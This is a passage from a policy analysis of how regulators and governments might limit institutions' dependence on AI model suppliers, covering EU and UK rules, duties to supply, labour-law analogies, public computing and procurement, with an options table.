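The Commission has since proposed to loosen the rules in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* describes an exemption for custom-made services, other than infrastructure, under contracts signed before 12 September 2025. The ban on switching charges would still apply. The exemption is meant to spare customers and providers the expense of reopening contracts they negotiated at length. It might cover a version of the model built specially for the insurer, which is also the kind of service that is hardest to leave. The amended rules would expressly let all providers include proportionate penalties in fixed-term contracts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. The package was still a proposal in July 2026.

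### Gatekeeper rules for clouds

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that many businesses have to go through to reach their customers. No cloud service had come under the act before December 2026. Cloud providers mostly sell to companies under negotiated contracts, which makes their users hard to count against the act's thresholds.

The European Commission can also designate a company that does not meet the thresholds, after an investigation. On 25 June 2026 it took the preliminary view that it should designate Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure, the two largest clouds in the EU. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cited lock-in and high switching costs. The Commission also found that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor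 in cloud procurement", and that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the new demand from AI.

The Commission confirmed both designations on 8 December. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) identifies two duties that clearly apply to clouds. A gatekeeper may not restrict users from switching between software services on its platform, and it must give them continuous, real-time access to their data. For example, the insurer would have grounds to complain if Azure made it awkward to run another company's agents there. The companies have six months to comply and can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for a breach.

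Nobody can yet measure the effect, and it may be modest. Kirkwood points out that few of the act's other duties suit cloud services, and the Commission is still investigating whether the act is the right tool for them. Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Amazon will challenge its designation in court, while Microsoft objects that the Commission ignored the growing power of Google Cloud. Google has 14% of the world market, compared with 28% for AWS and 21% for Azure, so there is a case for starting with Amazon and Microsoft. But Google also develops one of the three leading families of models, which gives it power over customers that its cloud market share does not measure.

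The designations also leave out Anthropic and OpenAI. These designations may make it easier to choose among the models a cloud offers, but they do not add models or stop a developer from withdrawing one.

### Oversight of critical suppliers

Financial regulators have gone further than others in treating technology suppliers as a danger to a whole industry. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan how they would leave the suppliers that support their important functions, and to keep registers of their technology contracts. Supervisors collected these registers to identify the suppliers on which the sector depends, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. By combining the registers,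 supervisors can see when hundreds of firms rely on the same data centre, which no single firm's register would show.

TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that EU supervisors named 19 critical ICT providers in November 2025, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The list contains no specialist AI developer. At a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such companies could come under direct supervision, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) and PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026).

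Supervisors can question and inspect a critical provider and recommend changes, but they cannot order it to follow their recommendations. If it refuses to give them information, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, the maximum would be about $960,000 a day, or $175 million in total. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms stop using the provider, but that would interrupt the firms' work just as a withdrawal would. In *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) also raise doubts about how much control EU regulators have over providers with American parents when the list names some of their European subsidiaries.

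The British system is similar, except that the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. Its rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no suppliers for the first 18 months. A parliamentary committee complained about the delay and demanded that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026 (A&O Shearman, *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*). The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

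The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties in July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer, so by mid-November the Treasury had met the committee's demand on cloud providers but not on AI. Designating a cloud provider gives regulators some information about the machines that run a model, but no say over whether the developer retires the model, retrains it or stops selling it.

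British data suggest the gap matters more than it did. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. These systems were only about 7% of all the AI the firms reported. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, also reports that only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI they bought, against 77% for the AI they built. Most relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. Critical dependence on outside suppliers is a high or severe concern for 40% of respondents, and they expect that share to reach 63% within three years. The survey counts suppliers of every kind, so it does not show how many banks would stop working if one developer did.

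Financial authorities have moved from studying dependence on AI providers to warning about it. In May 2025 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority set up a consortium whose subjects include concentration among model providers (Bank of England, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). By June 2026 one of its workshops had concluded that the problem lay in models and computing, where firms have few alternatives. Its evidence included a survey of members' professional contacts, which is weak evidence about the sector as a whole (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). In August Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, wrote a letter urging firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once (Martin, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most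 immediate concern’*, 2026). In November the Bank of England added that frontier AI was making the financial system more interconnected through common technologies and providers (*Financial Stability Report*, 2026).

Most of these warnings are about cyberattacks. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 resilience test, which will cover cyber incidents and the disruption they cause. A lawful withdrawal would test banks differently, because after an attack the supplier is trying to restore the service, whereas in June 2026 Anthropic could not put Fable 5 back on sale until the US government let it. No European supervisor could have overruled that order, though oversight can make sure that banks have a way to carry on without the model.

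Oversight also costs money. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost. Banks and their customers will probably pay some of it through higher prices if the regulators charge the cloud providers.

### Duties to supply

A government could instead limit a supplier's freedom to turn customers away. English common law placed such a limit on innkeepers and ferrymen, and legislators later extended it to railways and telephone companies. A *common carrier* must serve anyone who will pay, on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. American telephone companies also need the regulator's permission to discontinue a service. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh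 Sitaraman, proposes applying this tradition to AI, with rules on equal access and limits on one company owning several stages of the supply chain.

Ordinary competition law rarely goes so far. In 1998 the EU's highest court ruled that an Austrian newspaper publisher would have to let a rival use its home-delivery network only if the rival could show it had no realistic substitute. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's direct access to Claude in 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf would have struggled to meet the court's test, because it could offer its customers other developers' models. A common-carrier rule would have helped it, because Anthropic kept supplying similar companies that OpenAI wasn't buying.

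A duty to supply achieves little without some control over price, because a supplier could comply by making an offer that nobody would accept. Price control is harder for AI than for a railway. Serving the insurer costs A $20 million a year, and the insurer's share of training would add $15 million. If the regulator let A charge only its running costs, A could not train its next model. A price of $35 million would save the insurer $15 million compared with the $50 million it pays when locked in, but it would still be more than the $30 million the insurer could have negotiated before it built anything around A's model. The regulator would also have to recalculate these costs every few months as the products change.

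Requiring a developer to charge old and new customers the same price, without controlling what that price is, would be easier to run than price control. It would give large buyers the protection against lock-in that published prices already give small ones, but large buyers would lose their private discounts. With only three leading developers, public prices would also make it easier for them to keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

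When computing power runs short, a duty to supply can only determine how the supplier divides existing capacity, because the duty doesn't create more.

### What labour law offers for essential services

Labour law has long dealt with a similar conflict, between people's right to withhold their work and the public's need for it. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, accepts a general ban on strikes only in narrow cases. The main one covers essential services, whose interruption would endanger life, safety or health, such as hospitals, water supply and air traffic control. The ILO's supervisory bodies generally do not count banking and insurance as essential, though they accept that a service can become essential if a strike lasts long enough. The ILO therefore considers how long a strike would take to cause serious harm, and it does not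 count lost company profits as harm.

Countries use three main instruments, and each would do something different for AI labour:

- **Notice.** American unions must give a hospital ten days' warning of a strike. Ten days would be of limited use to the insurer, which needs 60 to get another way of handling claims running.
- **Minimum service.** Italian law has unions and employers agree in advance which services will continue during a strike, under the eye of an independent commission. If A had to keep up a quarter of its normal work, the insurer would be as well protected as by a reserve model of that size.
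- **Arbitration.** Where a country bans strikes, the ILO expects it to give workers fast and impartial arbitration in exchange. An arbitrator told to ignore the insurer's switching cost would set A's price at $30 million instead of $50 million.

Britain's experience shows how such rules can backfire. A 2023 law let employers in some services name the staff who had to work during a strike. When the train operator LNER considered using it in January 2024, the drivers' union called five more days of strikes, and the company dropped the idea. No employer used the power, and Parliament repealed it in December 2025. A developer that disliked a legal duty could also retaliate, for example by refusing new customers in the country that imposed it.

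The rules fit AI suppliers better than they fit workers in two respects. An order to a company leaves its employees free to resign, so it avoids the serious intrusion on freedom that comes with forcing a person to work. It is also easier to keep a quarter of a model's capacity running than a quarter of a hospital, because the supplier can limit each customer's requests.

Rules designed for strikes fit even less well when AI labour is withdrawn permanently. Strikes end, usually in an agreement, but a developer that retires a model does not intend to run it again. Requiring developers to keep every old model available would tie up more computing hardware each year. Arbitration is also limited, because an arbitrator can choose a fair price between two offers but cannot find a midpoint on whether a model helps people build weapons.

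### Withdrawal for safety or conscience

Any duty to supply AI models needs a safety exception, because a developer that keeps a dangerous model on sale might put people at risk. Suppliers will be tempted to apply the exception too broadly. To limit abuse, regulators could let a supplier withdraw a model immediately, but only if it does so for every customer in the same position, and require it to send its evidence to a technically competent authority within days. They could also bar the supplier from selling products that rely on the model while it says the model is unsafe for others.

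It helps if the duty to supply covers the work rather than a particular model. A developer that had to provide *some* adequate model could withdraw a dangerous one without leaving a hospital with nothing. When Fable 5 disappeared, for example, customers still had Anthropic's older models. This approach would not satisfy a customer that needs the abilities that make the new model dangerous, but in that case the public's interest in safety is also strongest.

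Refusals of conscience are harder to deal with, because reasonable people disagree about them and no test can settle the disagreement. One option is to let suppliers enforce limits that they publish in advance and apply to everyone, but forbid them to add new ones during a contract. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have kept its two restrictions on military use, which had been in its terms from the start, but it could not have cut off Windsurf over who was about to buy the company. Belo would have been entitled to an explanation and a quick review.

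There is a reasonable case against leaving even that much to companies, because they do not answer to voters. If all three leading developers published the same limit, it would in effect be a law that no parliament had passed. But requiring developers to support every lawful use would remove a check where the law has not caught up with what AI can do. How serious each danger is depends largely on how many alternative developers there are. A single developer's refusal is an inconvenience if others will do the work, as the Pentagon found.

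### Public computing and public models

Governments can fund new alternatives. In February 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By November 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was describing a plan for seven, costing about €30 billion in public and private money.

Seven centres for €30 billion come to roughly €4.3 billion each, or €43,000 per chip including its share of the building. If the chips last five years and are always in use, each hour of use costs about €1 per chip before electricity and staff. If they are busy only half the time, it costs €2. Public centres therefore need enough users to keep this cost down, and a reserve for emergencies raises it because those chips are deliberately left idle. Together the seven centres would have about 700,000 chips, roughly three times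 as many as the one data centre that Anthropic rents from SpaceX.

A government with its own computing capacity also needs a model to run on it. Switzerland has shown that public institutions can build one. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with open weights, training data and methods, though it was already well behind the frontier. A government that wants a stronger fallback can run the best open-weight models from companies, most of which are Chinese, and pay people to test and maintain them. This costs far less than training a frontier model.

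Europe would still buy most of the chips from Nvidia, an American company, so the US government could restrict the supply. But this would take effect more slowly than losing access to a closed model, because chips already installed in Europe would keep working. An embargo would hurt as those chips wore out and as rivals bought better ones, so a government would have several years to respond instead of none.

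Public capacity could improve an institution's bargaining position even if the institution never uses it. If the insurer could send its urgent claims to a public centre during a dispute with A, it would have less to fear from a stoppage, and A could not charge it as much. But taxpayers would bear the cost, while much of the benefit would go to private companies that could have paid for their own reserves. The case for public money is stronger for hospitals, emergency services and small institutions that cannot keep their own reserves. Even for these, a government would have to decide in advance whose work takes priority, since a large withdrawal of AI labour would send everyone to the same machines.

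### The government as buyer

A government can also use its own purchases to make switching AI suppliers easier. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI. Its memorandum calls for contract terms on moving data and models to another vendor, handing over knowledge and clear pricing. If suppliers build export tools to meet such terms, other customers may be able to use them too.

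The rules took effect for new purchases that autumn, and early evidence is discouraging. The health department started listing its dependencies only after the order to stop using Claude, and agencies had accepted the OneGov offers without knowing what renewal would cost. An agency with a free product and a tight budget has little reason to pay for an exit plan.

Governments can also use procurement to widen the permitted uses of AI. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause applied to military contracts. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a clause that would license the government to use AI systems for any lawful purpose and bar those systems from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies. The clause would protect agencies from a supplier that changes its mind. It could also drive away careful suppliers, or push them to sell models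 for tasks they think the models can't do reliably.

Governments can go further than contracts and compel companies to supply them. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before others. The regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. The act is therefore well suited to getting the Pentagon computing capacity ahead of other customers. It is much less certain that the act could make a developer drop a restriction on use or retrain a model to do tasks it now refuses. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic but did not, so no court has ruled on the question.

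A priority order would harm other customers. Suppose A has sold all its capacity and the government takes 30% of it. If A cuts every other customer's capacity in proportion, its model will process 5,600 of the insurer's claims a day instead of 8,000. Staff on overtime can handle 3,000, so the backlog grows by 1,400 a day, and after about six weeks the insurer starts to miss its five-day promise. The insurer might be unable to recover damages from A, because the act protects companies that break a contract to obey an order.

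### When the government holds the leverage

Several of these measures would move control of the supply from companies to the state, and institutions may have as much reason to fear the state. Governments ordered both the broadest withdrawal of 2026 and the most punitive exclusion of a supplier. A state that runs the computing centres could refuse computing time to a university that criticises it. A regulator that can order a model withdrawn for safety could delay its return if the developer has offended a minister. Foreign institutions are even worse off, because they cannot vote in the country that controls their supplier and have little standing in its courts.

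This is partly a reason to choose measures that give customers rights. An insurer can use a right to switch without asking an official, whereas an emergency order works only when officials decide to use it. But customers' rights cannot increase the supply of a scarce model or protect people outside the contract, so governments will probably still need some powers of their own. Legislators can limit those powers with published criteria, expiry dates and quick access to a judge. Judges are an imperfect safeguard, though, since only one of the two courts in the Pentagon case ruled for Anthropic.

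The table sets out the options by their likely effects, with the insurer's figures as a guide.

| Option | Main effect | Main cost | Who bears it | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rights | Safer and somewhat cheaper exits, but most of the $40 million remains | Export tools, smaller discounts for long contracts | Suppliers, then customers | Customers |
| Gatekeeper rules for clouds | Freer choice of software and models within a cloud | Compliance and lawsuits | Amazon and Microsoft, then their customers | Customers and rival sellers |
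| Oversight of critical suppliers | Less harm from a stoppage, little effect on price | Inspections, tests and reserves | Suppliers and financial firms | Financial regulators |
| Equal-treatment or common-carrier duty | Fewer selective refusals, with lower prices only if a regulator sets them | Lost discounts, possibly less money for new models | Suppliers and large customers | Regulators and smaller customers |
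| Notice, minimum service and arbitration | Time to start a fallback, and urgent work continues | Capacity kept in use for unwanted models | Suppliers, then all customers | Customers with essential work, arbitrators |
| Public computing and open-weight models | Another outside option that developers cannot withdraw | About €4.3 billion per gigafactory, plus running costs | Taxpayers and private investors | The state, and institutions with access |
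| Lock-in rules for public purchases | Cheaper exits for agencies | Exit plans, testing and possibly higher prices | Taxpayers | Public agencies |
| Compulsory orders | Supply for defence in an emergency | Delays and lost work elsewhere | Other customers and the supplier | The executive |
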